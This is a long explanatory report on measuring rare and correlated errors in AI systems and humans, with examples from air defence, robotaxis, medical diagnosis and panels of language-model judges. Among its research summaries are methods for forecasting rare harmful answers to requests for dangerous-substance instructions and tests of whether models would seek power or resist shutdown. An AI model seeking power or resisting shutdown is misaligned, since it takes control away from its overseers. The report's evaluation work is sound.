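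Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require one, and a project that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk. The American military standard, with its software table, is open to the same criticism.

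### Searching, oversampling and extrapolating

When evaluators can't wait for failures to occur, they can search for them. They may have a program alter images until a classifier misreads one, or retrain a language model to bring out behaviour it doesn't normally show. Even one confirmed failure is useful because engineers can fix its cause, but a search doesn't measure how often failures happen. It may find a failure so contrived that it would never occur in service, and it may miss a common one because the searchers were altering the wrong thing. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a failure that did exist. Evaluators can check this by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds.

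Evaluators can oversample rare cases and still estimate how often errors occur overall. Suppose one radar contact in 1,000 is an airliner that has strayed from its route. A random test of 10,000 contacts would include about ten stray airliners, too few to estimate how often the machine shoots at them. The evaluators instead build 3,000 such cases, and the machine handles them all correctly. By the rule of three, they can be 95 percent confident that it shoots at no more than 0.1 percent of stray airliners, or at most one such error per million contacts. Random testing would have needed 3 million contacts to establish the same limit.

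This saving rests on three assumptions. The constructed cases must resemble real stray airliners. The evaluators must also know how common strays are. If a war closes the usual air routes and one contact in 50 is a stray, for example, the bound becomes one in 50,000. Most importantly, the evaluators must have correctly guessed which cases are likely to produce severe errors, because oversampling only protects against failures that somebody anticipated. If they used their other 7,000 tests on ordinary contacts and saw no severe errors, the bound for those contacts is still about 0.04 percent, roughly 400 times larger than the bound for the airliners.

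A third approach extrapolates from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using a small test to predict what a language model would do over a much larger number of requests. Most of the researchers were at the AI company Anthropic. A model's answers vary, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The researchers estimated this probability for every request in the test, including those that had never produced a harmful answer. Then they looked at how the highest probabilities rose as the test included more requests.

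They found a regular pattern. Take the probability of a harmful answer for the worst 1 percent of requests, then for the worst 0.1 percent, and so on. The negative logarithm of this probability shrinks by about the same factor at each step. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more steps bring it to 4.1, so the worst request in 100,000 should produce a harmful answer about 1.7 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented. In practice, the researchers fitted a line to the ten worst requests in the test.)

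Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72 percent were. Forecasts that are too low give false comfort, and this happened 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though a model's answers may not match what it does when free to act.

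An estimate within a factor of ten helps in deciding whether a behaviour is a practical worry or a remote one. It is too coarse for a close decision like the one about the uncrewed aircraft, where a factor of only 2.5 changed the answer. The researchers also tested the pattern only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test, while real models answer billions of requests. They assumed that requests in deployment would be of the same kind as those in the test, but acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it.

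In principle, the same approach could work for a weapon that gives each contact a threat score. Evaluators could record how close the scores of friendly aircraft come to the firing threshold and extrapolate to the highest score expected among a million such aircraft. The approach would fail for errors that happen without warning, such as a software fault that turns a very low score into a very high one.

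### Why a bound does not travel

In a discussion of the RAND report on a system-safety mailing list, one engineer noted that about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare ordinary crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this was true only if the cars drove "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Frequency matters as well as range because a test that includes some fog will still understate the danger if fog makes up 1 percent of the test and 20 percent of the winter.

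When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It can't adjust for time of day, because nobody has published how many miles people drive at each hour. The figures cover city streets but not freeways, in places with little snow. They also combine every version of the software since the service began, and the cars can request information from a human agent in ambiguous situations. The record therefore describes a changing system that has human help available. It is evidence for the safety of the next version only if the update has not introduced a new fault.

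Rates of severe errors are much harder to estimate for war. An air-defence crew may track friendly aircraft every day for years and never see a hostile missile, so peacetime offers many chances to observe whether the crew shoots wrongly but almost none to observe whether it misses a real attack. When war starts, the aircraft, the jamming and the rules for opening fire all change together, and civilian traffic may thin out or scatter. The enemy also learns to provoke the system's failures. Error rates from one war may not apply to the next, because both sides will have new equipment.

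Wartime decisions are also less independent than they look. If a battery handles 3,000 contacts over ten nights without a severe error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the severe error rate. But if the most likely cause of failure lasts all night, such as a wrongly set radar or an unfamiliar kind of jamming, the sample is closer to ten trials than to 3,000. Such a cause could be present on about a quarter of nights and not have appeared yet.

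Armies can still collect some comparable cases. In peacetime, they can run a new system beside the existing one, with no connection to the weapon, and record every friendly or civilian aircraft it would have shot at. Millions of real contacts would give a tight bound on wrong shots in peacetime, which is valuable because a battery on alert spends most of its time in those conditions. For a war, the evaluators would have to state which conditions they expect to change and widen the bound by judgement, because they cannot derive the amount from the peacetime record.

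### People's rare errors are poorly measured too

The same applies to the human in the comparison, which evaluators often forget. To confirm the human's severe error rate in the worked example, they would have to watch trained operators make 60,000 decisions without a severe error. At one decision a minute, that would take 1,000 hours of attentive work, and the operators would tire or learn the test. If the operators made only 1,000 decisions without a severe error, the upper bound on their severe error rate would be 0.3 percent, six times the machine's rate in that example. Evaluators who accept the lower human figure without such a test are relying on reputation.

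The medical evidence has the same weakness. In the Google study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, four of the physicians' 200 plans fell into the worst category, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 5 percent. On this evidence alone, the physicians might make severe errors less often than the worst of the Gemini models, or more than 20 times as often as the best.

Many people nonetheless believe that humans are very reliable, and there is a serious argument for this. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a LessWrong post, estimates error rates by dividing the number of accidents by the number of opportunities for one. With one death per 100 million miles and perhaps 100 decisions per mile, a driver makes a fatal mistake about once in 10 billion decisions. American shooters fire about 10 billion rounds a year and cause about 500 accidental deaths, or one per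 20 million rounds. For soldiers, the estimate is about one per 100 million rounds. No test of an AI system at the time came near such rates.

The estimate depends on how many decisions drivers are assumed to make. A commenter on the post objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, since they can correct most bad decisions with the next one. If the true number is one per mile, the estimated human error rate per decision is a hundred times higher. Others pointed out that engineers have spent a century designing roads, cars and procedures around the mistakes people make. Part of the low death rate is therefore due to safeguards such as guard rails, and a machine doing the same job would rely on safeguards designed for human errors, which may differ from its own.

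Another problem with the military figure is that it covers accidental deaths, such as when a rifle goes off while a soldier cleans it, but not cases where a soldier deliberately shoots a farmer he believes to be a fighter. A comparison with an autonomous weapon requires the number of wrong people shot at, divided by the number of times a soldier had somebody in his sights and had to decide whether to fire. Armies count rounds, but they don't record most of the occasions when a soldier rightly held fire.

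Even where people keep records, they miss many cases. The US road safety regulator estimates that about 60 percent of crashes with only property damage, and about 32 percent of those with injuries, are not reported to the police. Driverless car companies must report nearly every crash, even minor ones. Waymo adjusts the human figures for unreported injury crashes but not for unreported serious ones, because no good estimate of those exists. Its advantage in serious crashes may therefore be somewhat larger than it appears. On the other hand, Waymo leaves a crash out of its own count of serious crashes if it can't get the police report in time.

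The evaluators also have to decide which humans to compare the AI with. The figures for human drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their messages. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers who are watching the road, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. For a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, the average driver is the right comparison, because the cars would replace roughly average drivers. A commander choosing between a machine and a particular crew needs that crew's error rate at the time of day and in the condition in which they will be working. A crew that has practised together for years may be much better than average, or much worse in the fourth week of a siege, and a pooled human average would hide these differences.

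## When many copies of one system fail together

The error rates discussed so far describe a single decision-maker. An army that adopts an autonomous weapon may buy hundreds of copies running the same software, so they would all share any fault in it. As with the stranded robotaxis, an error rate doesn't show whether the copies fail at the same time.

### Two forces with the same average

Error correlation, written *r*, measures how strongly a mistake by one decision-maker is linked to a mistake by another. It is 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always err together.

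Suppose that a force has *n* units. Each unit's daily errors have a variance of *s*² (the average squared distance from the mean), and any two units have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the force's total is the sum of the units' own variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, which here is *r*·*s*². There are *n* units and *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so the total has a variance of

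*n*·*s*² + *n*(*n* − 1)·*r*·*s*² = *n*·*s*²·(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A higher *r* widens the spread in the number of errors without changing the average, and the effect grows with the size of the force. A correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the variance by about 6 in a force of 100 units and by about 51 in a force of 1,000.

Two hypothetical forces each have 100 air-defence batteries, and each battery shoots at a friendly aircraft on 1 percent of days. In the first force, the batteries err independently. In the second, they share a software fault that makes all of them shoot at a friendly aircraft on one day in 200. On the remaining days, each of these batteries errs independently about 0.5 percent of the time. The correlation between any two batteries' errors in the second force is therefore about 0.5.

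| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Average wrong shots per day** | 1 | 1 |
| **Standard deviation** | 1 | 7 |
| **Days without a wrong shot** | 37% | 60% |
| **Likely worst day in ten years** | 6 wrong shots | 100 wrong shots |

The second force would have about 18 such days in ten years, but most of the time it looks like the better force. A 30-day trial has an 86 percent chance of missing the shared fault. If it missed the fault, it would show the second force making about half as many wrong shots as the first.

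If harm adds up linearly, the two forces have the same expected loss and neither is preferable. The worst day matters when 100 wrong shots at once do more than 100 times the harm of one. An air force can replace one lost aircraft a day more easily than 100 lost in a morning, and 100 misdirected shots across a border may start a war where one would end in an apology. Shared faults are easier to fix, because engineers who find one can remove it from every copy with a single update, whereas 100 crews would have to be retrained.

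### How far a shared failure can run

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the failure goes uncorrected. A weapon's damage potential also depends on how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

He compares weapons that could all use the same sensor to hunt for enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive into any radar it finds. If the sensor mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy is more likely than the HARM to come across one. Its operators can stop launching more of them, but they may not be able to recall those already in the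 air. Each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, whereas a drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could keep hitting wrong ones until it ran out of missiles.

Multiplying this by the size of the fleet gives what Scharre calls aggregate damage potential. Suppose 50 such drones carry six missiles each and share the fault. If nobody can reach them, they could fire 300 missiles at friendly radars. A supervisor who recalls them after each has fired twice limits the total to 100. If every drone has its own operator who must approve each shot and stops approving after seeing one go wrong, the limit is 50, or lower if the operators warn each other.

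Scharre calls the worst outcome "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. It could result from a hacker, an enemy who has learned to trick the system, an unforeseen feature of the environment or an ordinary bug. He thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make the same mistake, and writes that human diversity "poses an inherent resilience against mass failures".

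### Failures that have happened

No army has suffered mass fratricide by autonomous weapons, but similar failures have occurred elsewhere. Scharre describes the first deployment of American F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when the onboard computers of eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the planes. Everyone knew where the date line was, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

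On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the agents fell behind. The human check worked well for single requests but became part of the common-mode failure, so an evaluator who had tested only single requests would have missed the problem.

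Systems can also fail together without being copies. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. Regulators found that an automated program had sold a huge number of futures contracts into a volatile market, and that high-speed trading programs belonging to different firms then rapidly passed the contracts back and forth. A five-second trading pause helped stop the fall. Each program was reacting to what the others did, so testing them one by one would not have revealed the danger. Two opposing fleets of autonomous weapons could interact in the same way.

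### Whether different models make different mistakes

An army could try to avoid shared faults by buying from several suppliers, but this works only if the suppliers' systems err in different cases. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called the opposite situation "algorithmic monoculture". As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker while leaving society worse off than noisier but independent judgments would. By this reasoning, a country's defence could become fragile because every unit sensibly chose the most accurate system.

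Separate suppliers don't help if they all train their systems on the same data. Cohen and colleagues consider a rare group that is missing from the shared data by chance. If one aircraft in 1,000 is of an unusual type, a random dataset of 3,000 aircraft has a 5 percent chance of containing none, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If it contains none, ten suppliers who train on it may all produce accurate systems that fail on that type. If each had collected its own data, it is very unlikely that all ten would have missed that type.

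The variance formula also gives a measure of how much independent judgment a panel contains. Dividing the total by *n* to get the panel's average divides its variance by *n*², which leaves *s*²·(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Independent judges would achieve the same variance with a panel of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

members. This is the effective number of judges. It can never exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand judges count as fewer than two.

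*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three count as about 1.2 independent judges. All three tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes". Spiro cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would count as about 2.1 independent judges.

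That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for both forecasters. If two forecasters stayed near 50 percent on every question, their errors would have a correlation close to 1, even if their small departures from 50 were unrelated. The human range comes from earlier research, which may have used different questions and a different definition.

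Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from more than 350 models and looked only at questions that both members of a pair got wrong. On one public leaderboard, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did models that were more accurate, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. (Random choice is a low bar, since some wrong answers tempt everyone.)

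Two 2026 studies tested newer models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses to a request. They compared five small open models, each prompted in two ways, with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

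| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecasting models (Spiro)** | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| **Models comparing sentences (Kohli)** | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| **Small models choosing responses (Hossain and colleagues)** | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| **Frontier models choosing responses (Hossain and colleagues)** | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the last two show the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, with fewer errors but more of them in common. The three frontier models were each right about 92 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time, but it was right only 93 percent of the time. In Kohli's study, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one.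 Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with the five small ones and raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, this mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, less often than the three frontier models from different companies. On a harder dataset about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those three models.

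The pattern has at least one apparent exception. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' answers strayed on 62 tasks. Eight models had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, the two that strayed least, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. With so few tasks, the true figure could well be 0.3. Two strong systems with different weaknesses may still exist, but a buyer who wants them has to test the particular pair on the particular job.

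### The objection that hard questions make anyone agree

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of this evidence depends on what the analyst counts as independence. Raghavan and Garg had helped make the case they criticise. Raghavan co-wrote the original work on monoculture, and Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.

Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time. If they err independently, both will be wrong on 4 percent of questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that neither model misses any, and each model gets 40 percent of the hard ones wrong, independently of the other. Both are then wrong on 16 percent of the hard questions, or 8 percent of all questions. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25, even though the models are unrelated.

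Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

But the statistical model has to infer difficulty from the answers. If every AI model has the same blind spot, the questions they all get wrong look hard, and their shared errors don't count as excess agreement. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, they found almost no excess agreement. It appeared once they added other companies' models. The researchers think they can't tell from the data whether the models on one of the leaderboards are fairly independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity.

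One approach is to measure difficulty using people or models other than those under study. Hossain and colleagues used the small models to judge which items were hard. After this adjustment, the average correlation among frontier models stayed at about 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people, which explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or about 14 percent with a finer scale. Across all the datasets, it never explained more than about a third. Shared difficulty therefore seems to explain some of these models' tendency to fail together, but not most of it. Both adjustments could still miss items that are hard only for the strongest models.

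The objection hardly matters for the worst day. In the example with hard questions, both models are still wrong together on 8 percent of cases instead of 4, and a force that relies on one to catch the other's mistakes will suffer those losses whatever the cause. Likewise, if fog makes every battery misread its radar, the force suffers the same losses even though fog is a difficult condition.

The objection does matter for comparing machines with people. People also find some cases harder than others, so a human panel would show some correlation too, and evaluators must give both panels the same cases. Kohli tried something like this and estimated that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models. But this comparison favours the people, because their own majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted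 as correct.

### Bias and scatter

The studies above compare different models, but the batteries in a fleet would usually all run the same one. Whether copies fail together then depends on the kind of error. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein explain the difference in their book *Noise* (2021). Bias is the average error, as when a bent sight makes every shot land low and to the left. Noise, or scatter, is the variation around that average, as when an unsteady hand spreads the shots about. The two add up in a simple way:

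mean squared error = bias² + variance

Adding copies reduces scatter, which varies between copies and partly cancels out, but it does not reduce the bias that all the copies share.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared error and scatter among copies of 15 small open models. They asked 529 questions, each calling for an estimate of a quantity that nobody can look up exactly, and collected 2.5 million answers. For the typical model, 91 percent of the variance in its errors came from the questions, meaning that all its copies tended to miss the same question in the same direction. The other 9 percent was scatter between copies. Averaging the answers of 30 copies therefore reduced the error by only 1.7 percent. If the copies had scattered around the right answer, the error would have fallen by more than 74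 percent.

Letting the copies discuss their answers made their shared error harder to detect, because anyone checking only for disagreement would have become more confident without good reason. After three rounds of debate, the spread within a team had fallen by 93 percent, but the shared error was unchanged, so the copies now agreed on roughly the same wrong answer.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They asked each model every question at least 30 times and calculated the share of its error that came from variation among its answers. This share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In larger models, it was lower on easy questions but tended to be the same or higher on the hardest ones. The researchers expect future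 AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be fairly good news for anyone running many copies of one model, because copies that fail at random seldom all fail at once.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) dispute the incoherence measure. If a model answers a question correctly eight times out of nine, its only error counts entirely as scatter, and it gets the maximum incoherence score of 1. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, it scores 0.125. A model can therefore score as more incoherent by becoming more accurate. In each of three model families, the largest model scored lower than the smallest on all four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question differ.

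For someone planning a fleet, the two findings are compatible. A model that is right eight times out of nine makes errors that its copies rarely share, while a model that is wrong eight times out of nine makes errors that its copies nearly always share. The disputed score therefore helps show which kind of error is left, but it doesn't measure how many errors there are. The results of Graham and colleagues suggest that copies of larger models behave more alike overall. In their test, 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each clear question 20 times. All 20 answers took the same position on 71 to 94 percent of questions, depending on the model.

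Much of this scatter comes from the randomness in how language models generate text. A target-recognition program may have no such randomness, and then two copies given the same image will always give the same answer. Any scatter in the fleet must then come from differences between the images, such as the angle or the light. An enemy who paints every truck with the same deceptive pattern removes some of those differences.

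### Why an average correlation can miss the worst case

Even a correct correlation doesn't determine how bad the worst day will be. In the force with the shared fault, all 100 batteries fail together on one day in 200. Another force might have no failures on most days, but on one day in 51, a random 51 of its 100 batteries fail. Both forces average one wrong shot a day with a correlation of about 0.5, so the variance formula gives about the same result for both. But the worst day has 100 wrong shots in the first force and 51 in the second.

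*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. For three or more models, the error rates and the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model using the correlation of every pair predicted only 2.3 percent. The gap grew with the number of models, so a calculation that works for two systems may greatly underestimate how often many systems fail together.

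The form of the question also affected how often all the models failed together. In a comparison on 79 science questions, at least one model got each question right when the answers were multiple-choice. When the same questions required a written answer, all the models failed on the same 10. With a short list of options, some model is likely to pick the right one by luck. A test that asks systems to choose between "hostile" and "friendly" may therefore understate how often they would all fail at an open task, such as working out what an unfamiliar formation of aircraft is doing.

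Evaluators should therefore count joint failures directly. They can give every system the same cases and record how many fail on each. They can also run the whole fleet through simulated days on which a map is wrong, a sensor update is faulty or a signal disappears. These counts will be small, so the rule of three applies to them too. If a fleet completes 300 independent simulated days without a mass failure, the true rate could still be as high as one day in 100.

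### People also fail together

Scharre's argument assumes that soldiers err independently, or nearly so, but human errors can also be linked and lead to mass fratricide. On the night of 11 July 1943, Allied gunners on the ships and beaches of Sicily shot down 23 of 144 American transport aircraft carrying paratroopers. German bombers had attacked shortly before, warnings about the transports had not reached everyone, and once one gun crew opened fire, others joined in.

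The same causes of shared error are present among people. Soldiers who have learned the same doctrine look for the same signs of an attack. A false report that the enemy is using stolen ambulances can reach every checkpoint on the same morning. In the episode that Ramos describes from Afghanistan, three apparently separate sources supported the same wrong target. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that people who hear each other's judgments tend to converge without becoming more accurate, much as the debating language models did.

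Accuracy and resilience can also conflict. Kahneman and his co-authors want organisations to reduce noise, for instance by giving everyone the same guidelines, and this can prevent many individual errors. But if a guideline is wrong in some unusual case, everyone who follows it will make the same error. Well-drilled crews may therefore make fewer mistakes than a loosely trained militia, but their mistakes may be more correlated.

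People probably still have some protection that copies of a program lack. One gunner may recognise the shape of a transport plane, another may have a jammed gun, and a third may disobey. How much protection this gives is unknown. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 is for forecasters, and the correlation between crews who share the same training, orders and radio network may be much higher.

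## Measuring whether humans and machines fail on the same cases

A human and a machine can also make the same mistake. If haze makes an airliner look like a bomber both to an air-defense battery's software and to the operator who must approve its shots, the operator's approval won't prevent the mistake. Separate error rates don't show this overlap. Two machines may each be right 90 percent of the time, but one may fail on the same cases as the operators while the other gets most of those cases right. To detect this difference, evaluators have to test people and machines on the same cases.

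### The paired audit

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose such a test for hospitals that want to use a language model as a second opinion on diagnoses. The same steps would work for other decisions:

1. The evaluators choose a set of cases and settle in advance how they will establish the right answer to each.
2. A person judges each case without help, and the evaluators record the judgment before the person sees the machine's.
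3. The evaluators run the machine on the same information, using the exact version they plan to deploy.
4. They mark both judgments and sort every case into one of four groups: both right, only the human wrong, only the machine wrong, or both wrong.

The machine shouldn't see the person's judgment either. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3 percent when it answered first.

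They illustrate the audit with an invented hospital that tests 1,000 cases:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| **Human wrong** | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The human is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and the machine in 7.5 percent. Both are wrong in 1.5 percent of cases, which is called the error overlap, or both-wrong rate. If their errors were independent, this rate would be the product of the two error rates, 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71 percent. The actual rate is 2.1 times that.

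The error correlation for right-or-wrong outcomes is called phi. If *h* is the human's error rate, *m* the machine's and *b* the both-wrong rate, then

phi = (*b* − *hm*) / √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *m*(1 − *m*))

The top of the fraction is the overlap beyond what chance would produce, and dividing by the bottom rescales it to a correlation. In the example, phi is 0.0079 / 0.077, or about 0.10.

When errors are rare, a phi of only 0.10 can mean far more joint failures than if the errors were independent. Suppose a human and a machine each err once in 1,000 cases, and the human also errs on a tenth of the cases the machine gets wrong. Phi is then about 0.10. Independent errors would produce about one joint failure per million cases, but here there would be 100.

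For someone designing a human check, the most useful figure is how often the person is right when the machine is wrong. In the hospital example, the machine gets 7.5 percent of cases wrong, and the doctors get 80 percent of those right (6.0 percent of all cases). If the errors were independent, the doctors would get 90.5 percent of those cases right, the same as their rate across all cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the both-wrong rate is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts. That limit is sensible for a hospital that plans to rely on independence, but it would also reject this machine, even though the doctors could correct most of its errors.

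### How many cases an audit needs

The 1,000 cases in the example contain only 15 shared errors, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the both-wrong rate runs from 0.9 to 2.5 percent. The whole interval is above the suggested limit, which is 0.86 percent here, so the machine does not meet it.

Even a pair with independent errors would almost never pass an audit of 1,000 cases. The hospital would expect about seven shared errors, but the whole interval would fall below the limit only if it found two or fewer. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000. If the interval includes the limit, they advise the hospital to judge more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

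Mistakes in the answer key cause a different problem, which adding more cases won't solve. When the key is wrong and both the human and the machine are right, their answers count as a shared error. If the key were wrong in 1 percent of the hospital's cases, this alone would add about 0.8 percentage points to the both-wrong rate, more than the whole rate expected by chance. Evaluators should re-examine every shared error before concluding that the human and the machine share a weakness.

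### Why separately built judges fail together

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s. In a method called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, three mediocre programs can be more reliable than one very good one. (Language models have made extra versions cheap, and programmers have begun experimenting with the idea again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).)

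Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Every version had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

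Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one version. For instance, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the two possible angles between them, 0 and 180 degrees. Versions from different universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain them. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the same mistakes as others.

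Knight and Leveson warn that they tested only one small program and that their result doesn't make the method useless. They also suggest that testing might contribute to the problem, because compilers and ordinary tests may be good at catching the odd slips that only one programmer makes but miss the subtle misunderstandings that many share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. An update could likewise make an AI system more accurate but less useful beside a person if it mainly fixed errors that people would have caught. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the audit after every major update.

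Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate work doesn't guarantee independent errors. Some cases are harder than others. Let *d* be the difficulty of a case, meaning the share of all programmers' versions that would fail on it. Two versions picked at random both fail on that case with a probability of *d*². Averaged over all cases, this gives

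both-wrong rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the rate at which both would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the excess over that rate. Errors are therefore independent only if every case is equally hard, which hardly ever happens. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the two unrelated models each erred 20 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 percent of questions, but the variance in difficulty raises this to 8 percent.

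Excess shared failures matter most when a design relies on very low failure rates. Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical population of programs that fail once in 5,000 cases on average. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five versions would fail less than once in a billion cases. If cases varied in difficulty by an amount they considered reasonable, reaching that rate would take 17 versions.

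Their formula is for judges from a single population, where the excess can't be negative. People and AI systems are two populations that may find different cases hard, so the variance becomes a covariance, which is negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose half of all radar contacts appear in heavy clutter, where a machine errs 20 percent of the time, and half in clear conditions, where it errs 2 percent of the time. If the operators have the same error rates in each condition, both are wrong on 2.0 percent of contacts. If the operators instead err 2 percent of the time in clutter and 20 percent in clear conditions, both are wrong on only 0.4 percent. The average error rate is 11 percent for the machine and the operators in either case, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.2 percent of contacts.

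Whether people and machines differ in this way has to be measured for each task. Fatigue increases errors in doctors but not in language models, and models invent references, which doctors seldom do. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they may make the same kinds of mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of breast cancer screening in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

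### How much overlap researchers have found

The largest comparison so far, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), uses tasks from the oversight of AI systems. It has 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some asked whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, some asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, and others were about facts or cultural knowledge. The researchers recruited 416 people online, took the most common answer to each question among three of them as the human judgment, and compared it with the answers of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

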